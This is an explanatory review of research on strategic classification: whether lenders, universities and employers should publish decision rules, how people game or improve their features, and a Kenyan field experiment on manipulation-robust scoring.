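A university or a bank makes decisions year after year, so it can learn from its mistakes while applicants learn from its past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models this as a long series of applicants, with an institution that may change its rule after each one. If the current rule is secret, applicants respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules, as students might do with the admission cut-offs of past years. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a higher γ means that applicants have longer memories.

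The researchers found that hiding the rule multiplies the largest number of mistakes the institution could make by 1/(1 − γ) in some cases and by a number called k_in in others. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10. The second, k_in, is the largest number of sets of features that people can change into the same set. For example, if applicants with nine other profiles could all make themselves look like a steady saver, k_in would be at least 10, counting the steady saver's own profile.

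Long memories hurt the institution because applicants keep responding to old rules after it has corrected them. In the one-feature example, a university that moves its secret cut-off from 50 to 52 will refuse qualified applicants until enough of them notice the change.

The result assumes that some available rule would judge everyone correctly, that the institution doesn't randomise, and that applicants may arrive in the worst possible order. It also assumes that applicants who see several equally good options may choose the one that is worst for the institution. This last assumption accounts for the factor k_in, which appears even under a published rule if people break ties this way. Shao and colleagues used this tie-breaking as a stand-in for the effect of wrong guesses. An institution that already had the perfect rule and never changed it could avoid mistakes with or without secrecy, so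 the multiplied bound applies to institutions that are still learning. It is also a worst case, and a typical bank might lose much less.

Updating a decision rule often doesn't reliably prevent gaming. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) simulated populations of lenders and borrowers who gradually adopted whatever strategies worked best. Lenders tended to become strict, which forced good borrowers to spend more on their applications. When lenders adapted faster, the populations could end up with unqualified borrowers successfully faking their data.

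### When a firm gains from openness

In the models so far, changing their features never makes people better qualified. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a hiring firm that uses both features that make people better at the job and features that only correlate with being good at it. They found a broad set of conditions under which the firm gains from publishing its algorithm, though applicants don't always gain.

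Suppose a software firm notices that its best programmers often belong to chess clubs and have usually taken a hard programming course. If it publishes both facts, everyone joins a chess club, and membership no longer helps the firm identify good programmers. But applicants can then stand out only by taking the course, so the firm gets better programmers. The applicants may be worse off, since many of them pay for the course and the club just to keep up with one another. Researchers later modeled how to design a score that rewards taking the course.

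The firm might still prefer secrecy for reasons unrelated to gaming. Carnegie Mellon University (2022) noted in its summary of the research that the model left out privacy and competition. If the firm published what it had learned about good programmers, its rivals would learn it too.

### Randomness and noise

An institution can also publish how it decides while leaving some of the outcome to chance. Braverman and Garg showed why this can work when raising the required score can't. Suppose the only possible scores are 1 and 2, and half of the applicants are unqualified and have a 1, while the other half are qualified and have a 2. Moving from 1 to 2 uses up half the value of being accepted. If the institution requires a 2, everyone gets one, and it can't require more because 2 is the highest score. Every rule without randomness is wrong about half of the applicants.

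Now the institution accepts everyone with a 2 and tosses a coin for everyone with a 1. An extra point would raise the chance of acceptance for an applicant with a 1 from 50% to 100%. This gain is worth exactly what the point costs, so nobody pays for the point. The institution is right about all the 2s and half of the 1s, or 75% of applicants, and no qualified person has to spend anything.

Once all applicants have shown their true scores, however, the institution could be right every time by skipping the coin toss and refusing everyone with a 1. If applicants expect this, they will go back to buying the extra point. Braverman and Garg proved for a wide class of costs that every random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule gives the institution this incentive. Some institutions also can't use such a rule because the law requires them to treat identical applicants alike.

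Noise in the data avoids the broken promise because the university can't remove it after the applications have come in. If a testing company reports scores only approximately, an extra point improves an applicant's chances only slightly. Noise could only make the university's decisions worse if applicants didn't game their scores, but Braverman and Garg found cases where, with gaming, it made the decisions more accurate. In some cases it also removed a gap in accuracy between two equally qualified groups that differed in how easily they could raise their scores.

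Sometimes it is better to show applicants the outcome of the random draw. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) studies an institution that draws a rule at random for each person in a long series. If applicants know only the probabilities, then in the worst case the institution keeps making several times as many mistakes as it would with the best fixed rule. If they see the drawn rule before they respond, its average error approaches that of the best fixed rule. The random draw protects the institution against an unfavourable sequence of applicants, and seeing the rule helps qualified applicants find a way to pass. In Braverman and Garg's example, by contrast, uncertainty about the coin toss stops people from gaming.

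### Publishing several possible rules

Institutions can also be deliberately vague, an idea that Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) applied to pay in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. Suppose a support worker should both answer calls quickly and solve callers' problems, and only she knows which is easier for her. If her employer publishes the bonus formula, she can concentrate on the easier task. If she doesn't know which task will count for more, she has a reason to work at both. The vague scheme depends on her dislike of risk but also exposes her to more risk, so she may want higher pay. Ederer and colleagues identified conditions under which such schemes are nevertheless better than transparent ones.

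*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models an institution that publishes a list of possible rules, which must include the real one. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people are qualified from 1.9 upwards, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to one point to be accepted. If the institution publishes its rule, the best it can do is require a score of 2. Everyone with at least 1 will then raise their score to 2, so the institution wrongly accepts those who started between 1 and 1.9 and is right about only 55% of applicants.

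Now suppose the institution still requires a 2 but announces that the cut-off is either 1.8 or 2, and applicants think 1.8 is nine times as likely. Going from 1.8 to 2 would cost 0.2 and raise the chance of acceptance by only 0.1, so it isn't worthwhile. Only people who already have more than 1.9 gain by going up to 2, and they are the qualified ones, so the institution's accuracy rises to 100%.

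This looks less attractive from the applicants' point of view. Those between 0.9 and 1.8, 45% of the total, put effort into reaching 1.8 and get nothing for it. The announcement was true, but it worked because applicants thought the wrong cut-off was probably the real one. If a few of them compared results and found that nobody with a 1.8 had got in, accuracy would fall back to 55%.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assumed instead that applicants expect the worst and change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule the institution lists. The institution could then keep anyone from responding by publishing its real rule together with the exact opposite, since nobody can satisfy both. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore added a regulator that limits how many rules the institution may list, or how far apart they may be.

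They tested the idea on artificial data with two features. In each case the institution used a rule with a straight dividing line, and they measured its accuracy after simulated people had responded.

| How the institution chose and published its rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained it as if nobody would respond | 62.9% |
| Trained it to allow for responses and published it exactly | 88.4% |
| Trained it together with one alternative and published both | 94.5% |
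| Trained it together with two alternatives and published all three | 99.2% |

The institution in the first row wrongly accepted unqualified people who gamed the rule. The institution in the second row set the bar so high that its only mistakes were rejecting qualified people, and other qualified people had to pay to meet the bar. With three possible rules, people gamed less than in the first row, and qualified people paid less than in the second.

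Vagueness helped here partly because a person who has to satisfy three straight-line rules at once must reach a region with corners, so the boundary between those who try and those who give up can bend. The researchers had created data in which a similarly bent boundary separated the qualified from the unqualified. The comparison shows that three published possibilities can beat one published straight line, but a single, more flexible rule might also have done well. Being vague only about the cut-off can't raise accuracy above the best that the same kind of rule could achieve if nobody responded.

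Another experiment used records of people in Alabama to predict employment, with simulated responses to the rule. More vagueness improved accuracy up to a point, after which it made no difference. But the accuracy of a rule trained for full disclosure and made vague afterwards soon fell to 50%, no better than guessing, since the data had equal numbers in each group. An institution therefore can't safely take a finished rule and just describe it more vaguely.

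That people prepare for the worst is also a strong assumption. In the example with scores from 1 to 100, suppose the institution says only that the cut-off lies somewhere between 50 and 100. An applicant with 98 would raise their score by two points to be certain of a place, while one with 60 would do nothing. Real applicants probably give more weight to what is likely.

### How long a rule stays secret

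All these advantages of secrecy last only as long as people don't know the rule. Some rules leak, as Hardt and colleagues warned, and people can work out others from the decisions they produce. If a cut-off is a whole number from 1 to 100, someone who could apply with any score she liked would need at most seven attempts to find it, because each answer lets her rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. She can usually apply only with the score she has, but people with different scores can pool their results.

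Groups have tried this with much more complicated rules. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, which collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the German credit score while it was still secret. An institution can slow down such efforts by changing its rule often, but then honest applicants are also responding to an old rule, which Shao and colleagues warn about.

People can now also ask an AI model for advice. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as advisers in five settings, including hiring, loans and public assistance. Each model advised 1,000 simulated applicants on how to divide their effort among a few features, such as income and number of credit lines. The models had no access to the decision rule. On average, applicants who followed the advice raised their scores about as much as theoretical applicants who knew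 the rule, and sometimes more. This was possible because the theoretical applicants worked with a simplified version of the rule and tried to save effort.

The models had information on which features the applicants could change, so they had to estimate only how much each one mattered. General knowledge helps a lot with many of these features. Almost any lender prefers a higher income and a lower debt ratio, so keeping the exact weights secret does very little to protect such a rule. Secrecy would probably better protect a rule that used features nobody would think of. The applicants were also simulated and followed the advice exactly, and the advice often improved their qualifications as well as their scores.

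AI advice might even reduce the harm that secrecy does to a well-prepared institution. The harm arises because the institution can't tell what applicants will guess about its rule, and Ghalme and colleagues showed that it can train the rule to allow for their guesses if it knows them. If many applicants consult the same few models, the institution can consult them too. Xie and colleagues found that the models' advice varied more between applicants than the theory predicts, so this would work better for predicting the average response than any one person's.

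## An experiment in Kenya with a published scoring rule

Most of the models of secrecy make assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their features. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025) measured this difficulty in a field experiment in Kenya and used the measurements to design scoring rules that would stay accurate after publication. They then showed people the rules and paid them according to their scores.

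The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender's app decides on small loans based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. One fraudster had spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a single day. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person, such as someone with a high income.

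### From costs to weights

In this method, the institution first measures how hard each behaviour is to change, then predicts how people will respond to any given set of weights, and finally chooses the weights that will be most accurate after people respond.

Suppose a rule pays a person β for each extra text message, and changing her count by z costs her ½cz². After z extra texts, the next one costs her about cz. She stops when cz equals β, so she changes her count by β/c, which is larger when β is higher and smaller when c is higher.

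An ordinary method chooses a constant α and a weight β to fit the behaviour in past data, x, to the right decision, y. It minimises the average of

(y − α − βx)²

The adjusted method replaces past behaviour with the behaviour it expects under the new rule:

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

When a rule uses several features, each has its own weight and takes a different amount of effort to change. That effort also varies between people, which is the main reason gaming makes the rule less accurate. If everyone sent ten more texts, the institution could lower the constant in the rule and its decisions would be just as accurate. But if only some people send more, a high count may belong to someone with the quality the institution is looking for or to someone who finds texting easy.

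In an invented example, a lender estimates applicants' reliability from their numbers of texts and calls, which both measure it with random error. Texts are the better evidence because the variance of their error is half the variance of reliability, while for calls the two variances are equal. Applicants can't change how many calls they make, and half of them can't change how many texts they send. The other half, who are equally reliable on average, have a c of 1/8, so they raise their text counts by eight times the weight the lender puts on texts. The table gives average squared errors, scaled so that giving everyone the same score has an error of 1.

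| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Error if nobody responds | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Adjusted | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Under the ordinary rule, the applicants who can send more texts add 4 to their text counts and so 2 points to their scores. If the lender took a point off everyone, every score would still be a point too high or too low because of gaming. The adjusted rule shifts weight to calls. The same applicants add only 1.6 to their text counts and 0.32 points to their scores, because they have less reason to send texts and each text adds less to the score.

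Many companies instead keep their rule secret and refit it to new data from time to time. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach with three features, in a setting designed to make gaming matter a great deal. The rule never settled down and kept swinging between high and low weights on the feature that was easiest to game. After a thousand rounds, its average squared error was still above 1,000, compared with about 7 for the adjusted rule.

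### Less weight than the data suggest

Even when refitting settles on a stable rule, that rule gives too much weight to features that people can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik proved this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020) for a rule with one feature, where people differ both in the quality the institution cares about and in how readily they game the rule.

Suppose a weight of 1 fits the old data perfectly, but gaming at that weight would add as much variation to the feature as it already had. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality and the constant allows for the average response, their model gives the following results.

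| How the institution sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fits it to data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1 |
| Refits it until it matches the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chooses the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data the institution already has, and with the same data a slightly lower weight would work almost as well. But a lower weight also gives people less reason to game the rule, which makes the data more informative. This gain is larger than the loss, so the best weight is below 0.68.

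Once the institution uses a weight of 0.59, people game less, and the weight estimated from the new data is 0.74. The institution has to keep using 0.59 anyway, because people will game more again if it switches. Braverman and Garg's coin toss had a similar weakness.

FICO made a change of this kind when it reduced the boost for authorized users. But Björkegren and colleagues note that their method may instead raise a feature's weight if the people who find it easy to change are also the ones the institution wants, because their gaming is then useful evidence.

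### Paying people to change their phone use

The Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones, partly in markets and other public places. The participants came to the centre, answered a survey and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as when they called or texted and how full their battery was. Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday.

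In control weeks, participants got a flat payment whatever they did. In other weeks, the app offered a reward for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few challenges instead deducted money for each action. Because rewards were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed people's behaviour.

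By their estimates, a reward of one cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while the same reward per call would lead to only two more calls. The average length of a person's calls hardly responded to rewards. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then built two rules for each target. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard method that forms a weighted sum from a small number of useful predictors. The adjusted rule allowed for the measured costs. Both used at most three behaviours, so that participants could read them on a small screen. These are the two rules for guessing income:

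| Behaviour in a week | Cost of changing it (c) | Ordinary rule, cents per action | Adjusted rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The adjusted rule cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters but keeps most of the original weight on calls, which are about 14 times as costly to change as texts.

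### Hidden and published formulas

From November 2019 to January 2020, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Other targets included intelligence, marital status and skill with technology. The experiment randomly assigned each person's target, which rule applied and whether they could see the formula. According to the journal version's online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), participants with a hidden formula learned only the target, while those with a published one also saw the weights in plain words and could use a slider calculator to see what they would earn. Nobody who had seen a formula later got a hidden one for the same target.

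When participants could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour across all the rules were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when it was hidden, although most of the individual estimates were imprecise. Under the hidden income rule, for instance, participants seem to have sent more texts and made fewer calls, both of which lowered their pay.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each payment with what the person should have received given her actual income, test score or other characteristic. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical gap between the two amounts and gives more weight to large errors.

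| Condition, all targets together | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from the hidden ordinary rule to the published adjusted one raised the error by only 9.3%, so the adjustment removed 59% of the increase caused by publication, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points. Publishing the adjusted rule raised its error by 11% compared with keeping it hidden. When both rules were public, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary one's, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the gap was only $0.19, which could easily be chance.

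The first row shows that the adjustment costs only eight cents when nobody games. Secrecy made both rules more accurate, so the price of opacity, as Ghalme and colleagues measure it, was negative even for the rule designed to withstand gaming. One likely reason is that the Kenyan rules had no cut-off. A participant who guessed wrongly lost a few cents, whereas a good applicant in Ghalme and colleagues' model could lose a whole loan.

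The estimated loss from transparency is less certain than the adjusted rule's advantage. The 23% estimate was 17% in a 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, which put the loss for the adjusted rule at only 6%. The appendix repeats the comparison without people whom the app had earlier paid to change the relevant behaviours. In that sample, the published adjusted rule still had a lower error than the published ordinary one ($4.11 against $4.68). But both rules had higher errors when the formula was hidden, at $5.12 for the ordinary rule and $4.41 for the adjusted one. The hidden-formula figures are imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45 for the ordinary rule, but they give no evidence that publication did harm.

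The model of people's responses was better at identifying fragile rules than at predicting the size of their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the published ordinary rule, far above the actual $4.64. For the adjusted rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues infer that an institution may not need to know exact costs if it knows which weights to avoid.

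The researchers also used the Kenyan data to simulate two simpler remedies. Leaving out the features that were easiest to change made the rules harder to game but also removed useful evidence, and in extreme cases left no features worth including. Repeated refitting came close to matching the adjusted rule's performance after about four rounds, then got worse.

### Small rewards and weak predictions

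The income and intelligence rules had little accuracy to lose. Even in weeks without rewards, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so a rule based on it hardly did better than paying everyone the same. The researchers favoured targets for which the two rules differed clearly. They acknowledge that such targets may be unusually sensitive to gaming, so the adjustment might help less on a typical target. They also lost a week of data and one target to technical faults.

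Average payments were close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, then about $4.80, but any one action changed a payment very little. Under the published ordinary rule for income, ten more calls earned a participant about six cents. An applicant for a large loan has much more to gain, so costs measured with small rewards may not predict what she would do. She would also have more time to change her behavior. Each challenge lasted less than a week, which left little time for people to learn tricks from friends or for anyone to sell a service like the American trade in credit histories.

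A lender could use the same method to measure how hard features are to manipulate, by offering randomly chosen customers small rewards for changing one feature at a time. A fraud investigator would find this much harder, because a welfare agency can hardly pay claimants to register false addresses to see how easy it is, and skilled cheats would have good reason to hide what they can do. The difficulty also changes over time, for instance when a phone company cuts its prices or someone writes software that sends the texts automatically.

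Asking people to estimate these costs is cheaper than measuring them in an experiment. The researchers had 171 people, mostly American online workers, predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards for different behaviours. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet in a simulation of the published income rule, weights based on these guesses reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 obtained with the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made practically no difference. Market prices are another possible source. For example, a lender can use the fees for renting a stranger's credit history to estimate roughly what it costs to raise a score that way.

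Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, so the researchers could treat every response to the income rule as gaming. Their 2020 draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, explicitly excludes behaviours that affect the outcome, such as paying off a debt, which may affect whether a borrower can repay the next one. Frankel and Kartik note that the best weight on such behaviours is higher, because the effort people put into raising their scores is productive.

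## Designing a score so that gaming it takes real improvement

Some institutions want people to respond to their scores. A school hopes that exams will make students study, and a lender gains if applicants start paying their bills on time to get a loan. Such an institution might publish its rule without worrying about gaming if the easiest way to raise a score were to do what it wants. Most of the models described so far can't represent such a rule, because they assume that people never become better qualified by changing their features.

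### Paying for one task among several

Economists encountered this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the test left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

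In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and don't mind how they divide it. Suppose a teacher is willing to work 40 hours a week, and the school asks her to spend 15 of them on writing and discussion. If the school pays her even a small bonus for test results, and all her tasks are equally tiring, she earns most by spending every hour on test material. They proved that when the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus. This can hold even if the employer can measure the rest of the work well.

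The result depends on the tasks competing for the same hours. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach advanced ones, the optimal bonus for test results in the model is larger. An employer can also give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A lender can't divide an applicant's activities like that, but it can look for behaviour that raises several measures at once.

Bonuses can also encourage effort that isn't teaching at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her students answers to a state test in order to improve her own performance rating.

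### Two marks that reward studying together

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a score can prevent this. In their model, a person has a limited budget of effort to divide among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features, and the institution sees the features but not the activities:

feature i = f_i(α_1i × x_1 + α_2i × x_2 + …)

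score = β_1 × feature 1 + β_2 × feature 2 + …

Here x_1 is the effort she puts into activity 1, and α_1i is the rate at which that effort raises feature i. The function f_i allows for diminishing returns. The institution chooses the weights β, and the person then divides her effort to get the highest score.

Their main example is a class with an exam and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, or she can cheat on the exam or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 10 exam marks and an hour of copying adds 20 homework marks. An hour of studying adds 6 exam marks and 12 homework marks, which is 60% of what the dishonest method adds in each case. The table shows how many points an hour of each activity adds to her final grade.

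| What counts towards the grade | Studying | Cheating | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Homework only | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Exam and homework marks equally | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| Exam marks in full, homework marks at half | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Scoring students on either mark alone rewards dishonesty. So does adding the two marks, because homework is so easy to copy. The last scheme works because it weights each mark inversely to how fast a student can fake it, so an hour of cheating and an hour of copying add the same amount to the score. If that amount is 1, an hour of studying adds 0.6 through each mark, or 1.2 in total.

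With these weights, studying is at least as good as either dishonest method whenever

(studying's exam rate ÷ cheating's exam rate) + (studying's homework rate ÷ copying's homework rate) ≥ 1

If the sum is below 1, no weights will make the student prefer studying. Suppose an hour of studying adds only 4 exam marks and 8 homework marks. She can get the same exam marks from 24 minutes of cheating and the same homework marks from 24 minutes of copying, so the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. She can use the remaining 12 minutes to raise her marks further, so she would prefer cheating and copying under any grading scheme that rewards higher marks, however complicated.

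The teacher would have to change the rates instead. If stricter supervision halved the speed of cheating, studying would raise exam marks 0.8 times as fast as cheating, and the sum would be 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly treat restricting competing activities as a substitute for rewarding the desired one.

### Why a simple score is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version of this condition. An institution can get people to choose a given mix of activities if and only if they can't swap those activities for others that take less effort and leave every feature at least as high. The size of the effort budget and how quickly returns diminish affect the right weights, but not whether this is possible.

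Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any score that rises with the features can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. If some swap takes less effort, it defeats every such score. If none does, duality, a standard result about linear programmes, guarantees that there are weights under which no swap earns a higher score for the same effort. An institution therefore doesn't need an unreadable model to give people good incentives, at least under these assumptions. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open what happens when the institution can only accept or refuse people, as a lender does with a pass mark.

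The condition also shows when gaming takes less effort than real improvement. Suppose an hour of reading practice adds 3 marks in reading, an hour of writing practice adds 3 in writing, and an hour of learning test tricks adds 2 in both. A teacher can get a student to practise reading by counting only the reading mark, or writing by counting only the writing mark. But she can't get the student to practise both, because an hour split evenly between them adds 1.5 marks to each subject, and 45 minutes of learning tricks adds the same.

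The best features to score are ones that honest effort improves together but that people have to fake separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a restaurant platform could combine the quality of reviews with the number of visitors. An owner would have to pay for fake reviews and fake visits separately, while better food would improve reviews and attract more visitors. Community Notes similarly requires notes to get good ratings from people with opposing viewpoints.

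### Different people and lasting effort

The model assumes that everyone faces the same rates and that the institution knows them. But a student whose friend can get her the exam questions may be able to gain 20 marks an hour by cheating. For her, the first sum becomes 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so no grading scheme will make her study, even though one works for her classmates. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) reports a result by Alon and colleagues that nonlinear scores can achieve more than linear ones when people differ in this way. Nonlinear scores may be harder to understand, however.

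Repeated scoring can help, because real improvement often lasts. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a model by Harris and colleagues in which improvement carries over to later rounds and gaming doesn't, which widens the range of behaviour an institution can encourage. In the failed example, where the sum was 0.8, suppose the student's learning helps her just as much next term. An hour of studying is then worth 1.6 over two terms, while an hour of cheating is still worth 1. Similarly, if a credit score uses many months of balances, a borrower has to repeat a trick that would work once on a score based on a single balance.

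### Knowing what causes what

The teacher in the example knows that studying produces knowledge and cheating doesn't, but institutions are often less sure which behaviour leads to real improvement. An employer might expect rewards for punctuality to make staff more productive, but *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) cites evidence that such rewards don't.

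Suppose a lender finds that 90 out of 100 past borrowers who had taken a money-management course repaid their loans, compared with 70 out of 100 who hadn't. The course may have taught people to keep up their payments, or careful people may have been more likely both to take the course and to repay. The lender's records could look the same either way. Now suppose the lender gives points for the course, and everyone in a similar group of 200 applicants takes it. If the course causes the difference, 180 of them will repay. If it doesn't, only 160 will, and the lender will have lost a useful way to tell which applicants are more likely to repay.

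Miller and colleagues proved that reliably designing scores that encourage improvement requires solving causal problems of this kind. Their argument imagines a procedure that finds such a score whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. Suppose a software company knows that skilled engineers contribute more to open-source projects, but not whether skill leads to contributions or contributions build skill. It uses the procedure to look for a score that would raise skill if people could change only their contributions. Finding one would show that contributing builds skill, while failure would show that skill leads to contributions.

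By asking one such question for each pair of directly linked variables, the company could work out the direction of every link. It generally can't learn this from past data without further assumptions, so the procedure must have used some other causal knowledge. The proof assumes that some change to a cause would raise its effect on average. Miller and colleagues showed that this holds in a large class of models.

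Good design is still possible despite the theorem. The lender could offer free places on the course to randomly chosen applicants and later compare their repayments with the other applicants'. But it would have to wait for the loans to fall due and run a new experiment for each doubtful feature.

A score doesn't have to contain only causes of the desired quality. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but people may still study for the exam if studying is the easiest way to raise their mark. Miller and colleagues gave a mathematical example in which a rule uses only a feature that results from the quality and still encourages improvement, because changing the feature together with its cause is easier than faking the feature alone. An institution therefore has to know both what people will do to raise a feature and how those actions affect the quality.

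*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) identifies conditions under which a rule based on the causes of an outcome reaches the best possible accuracy. If the available data leave only a limited range of cases ambiguous, and people are willing to change enough, the rule gives them a reason to move out of that range. A rule based on mere correlations risks being gamed instead.

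### Learning from people's responses

An institution might learn which features matter just by publishing a score and watching what happens. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a university whose records show that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success.

Suppose the university rates each student's grades and car from 0 to 10, and the two ratings have always matched exactly. A student's later success, on the same scale, has always equalled her grade. The university can't tell from these records whether to put all the weight on grades, all of it on cars, or half on each. It publishes the half-and-half rule, and a student with a 5 for both rents a car rated 9. The rule predicts a success of 7, but she achieves only 5. When the university refits its rule, the only weights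 that fit both her and the earlier students are 1 for grades and 0 for cars, so next year's applicants have no reason to rent a car.

In the full model, each person changes whichever feature raises her score most for the money she spends, and the institution regularly refits its weights to all the data so far. Bechavod and colleagues proved that the weights approach the true effects for features that enough people have changed. The institution has a stable target to learn because the same formula links the features to success both before and after people respond. Repeated refitting never settled down in Björkegren and colleagues' simulation, but there changing a feature had no effect on the outcome.

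The institution learns nothing about the effects of features that nobody changes. Bechavod and colleagues therefore proposed that when several sets of weights fit equally well, the institution should pick one with large weights on untested features. This gives people a reason to change those features, and the institution eventually learns the effects of them all. A real university might find this hard to defend, because it would be giving applicants a strong reason to spend their own money renting cars just so it could learn whether cars matter.

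Fake changes can also mislead the institution. If students forge their grades, a university may see no improvement in their later results and wrongly conclude that real grades don't matter either. And if everyone who takes an extra mathematics class also hires a tutor, the university can't separate the effect of the class from that of the tutoring. The model also assumes that the institution sees everyone's outcome, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

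### When applicants can both game and improve

Even an institution that knows which changes are real improvements may have to choose between accuracy and encouraging improvement. Ahmadi and colleagues studied this choice in a model where some features reflect improvement and others can be gamed.

In an invented example, a bank gives applicants points for savings and for past card use. An applicant is a good risk if her points add up to at least 10. Extra savings make her safer. Her past card use is also accurate evidence, but tidying up her balances just before applying adds points without making her safer. A loan is worth 1 to her, and each extra point costs her 0.25 for savings and 0.1 for card use. The table shows what happens to two applicants under three published rules.

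| Published rule | Bad risk: 6 savings points, 2 card points | Good risk: 3 savings points, 8 card points |
|---|---|---|
| Savings + cards of at least 10 | Games the card points for 0.2 and gets the loan, still a bad risk | Gets the loan at no cost |
| Savings + cards of at least 20 | Can't afford to reach 20 and is refused | Games the card points for 0.9 and gets the loan |
| Savings + 0.3 × cards of at least 10 | Saves more for 0.85 and gets the loan, now a good risk | Can't afford to reach 10 and is refused |

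The first rule is the true standard. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that publishing it works best when the feature that earns the most points for the money is a real improvement. Here that feature is card use, which earns 10 points per unit of cost, compared with 4 for savings. The second rule raises the passing score by exactly the amount that people are willing to game, so it judges everyone correctly, but nobody improves.

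The third rule makes saving the easier way to raise a score, because a unit of effort spent on card use now adds only 3 points. But it gives too little credit to people whose card records were already good. A cut-off of 9.3 would let the good-risk applicant in the table get a loan by saving, but it would also accept someone with 9.3 savings points and no card points, who is a bad risk.

Ahmadi and colleagues found an efficient method for checking whether any weighted sum can classify everyone correctly and also get everyone who can improve to do so. A bank choosing from a limited list of criteria can also efficiently find the choice that produces the most good loans without any bad ones. The problem becomes NP-hard if the bank accepts a few bad loans in return for more good ones.

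In this example, a small weight on a gameable feature eliminates gaming because each extra point takes as much effort as the last, so applicants use only the easiest route. In *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and Liu (2020) assumed that combining changes to several features takes less effort. They found that if a rule gives any weight to a feature people can fake, almost everyone who responds will fake it to some extent. The only complete protection is to leave the feature out, which may discard useful evidence. Their method accepts some gaming and trains a rule to make few mistakes if people only game and to accept many of those who only improve. In their tests, it produced more improvement and less gaming than existing methods, with similar accuracy.

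The possibility of improvement also affects where an institution should set its cut-off. A rule designed to withstand gaming needs a higher cut-off than one for people who never respond to the rule. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) showed that if people who raise their scores really improve, the best cut-off on a single feature lies at or between these two. They assumed that someone who raises her score becomes as likely to be qualified as people who had that score all along. This is a strong causal assumption, and it would be false for the course on managing money if the course merely attracted people who were already careful.

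### Uncertain results and fairness

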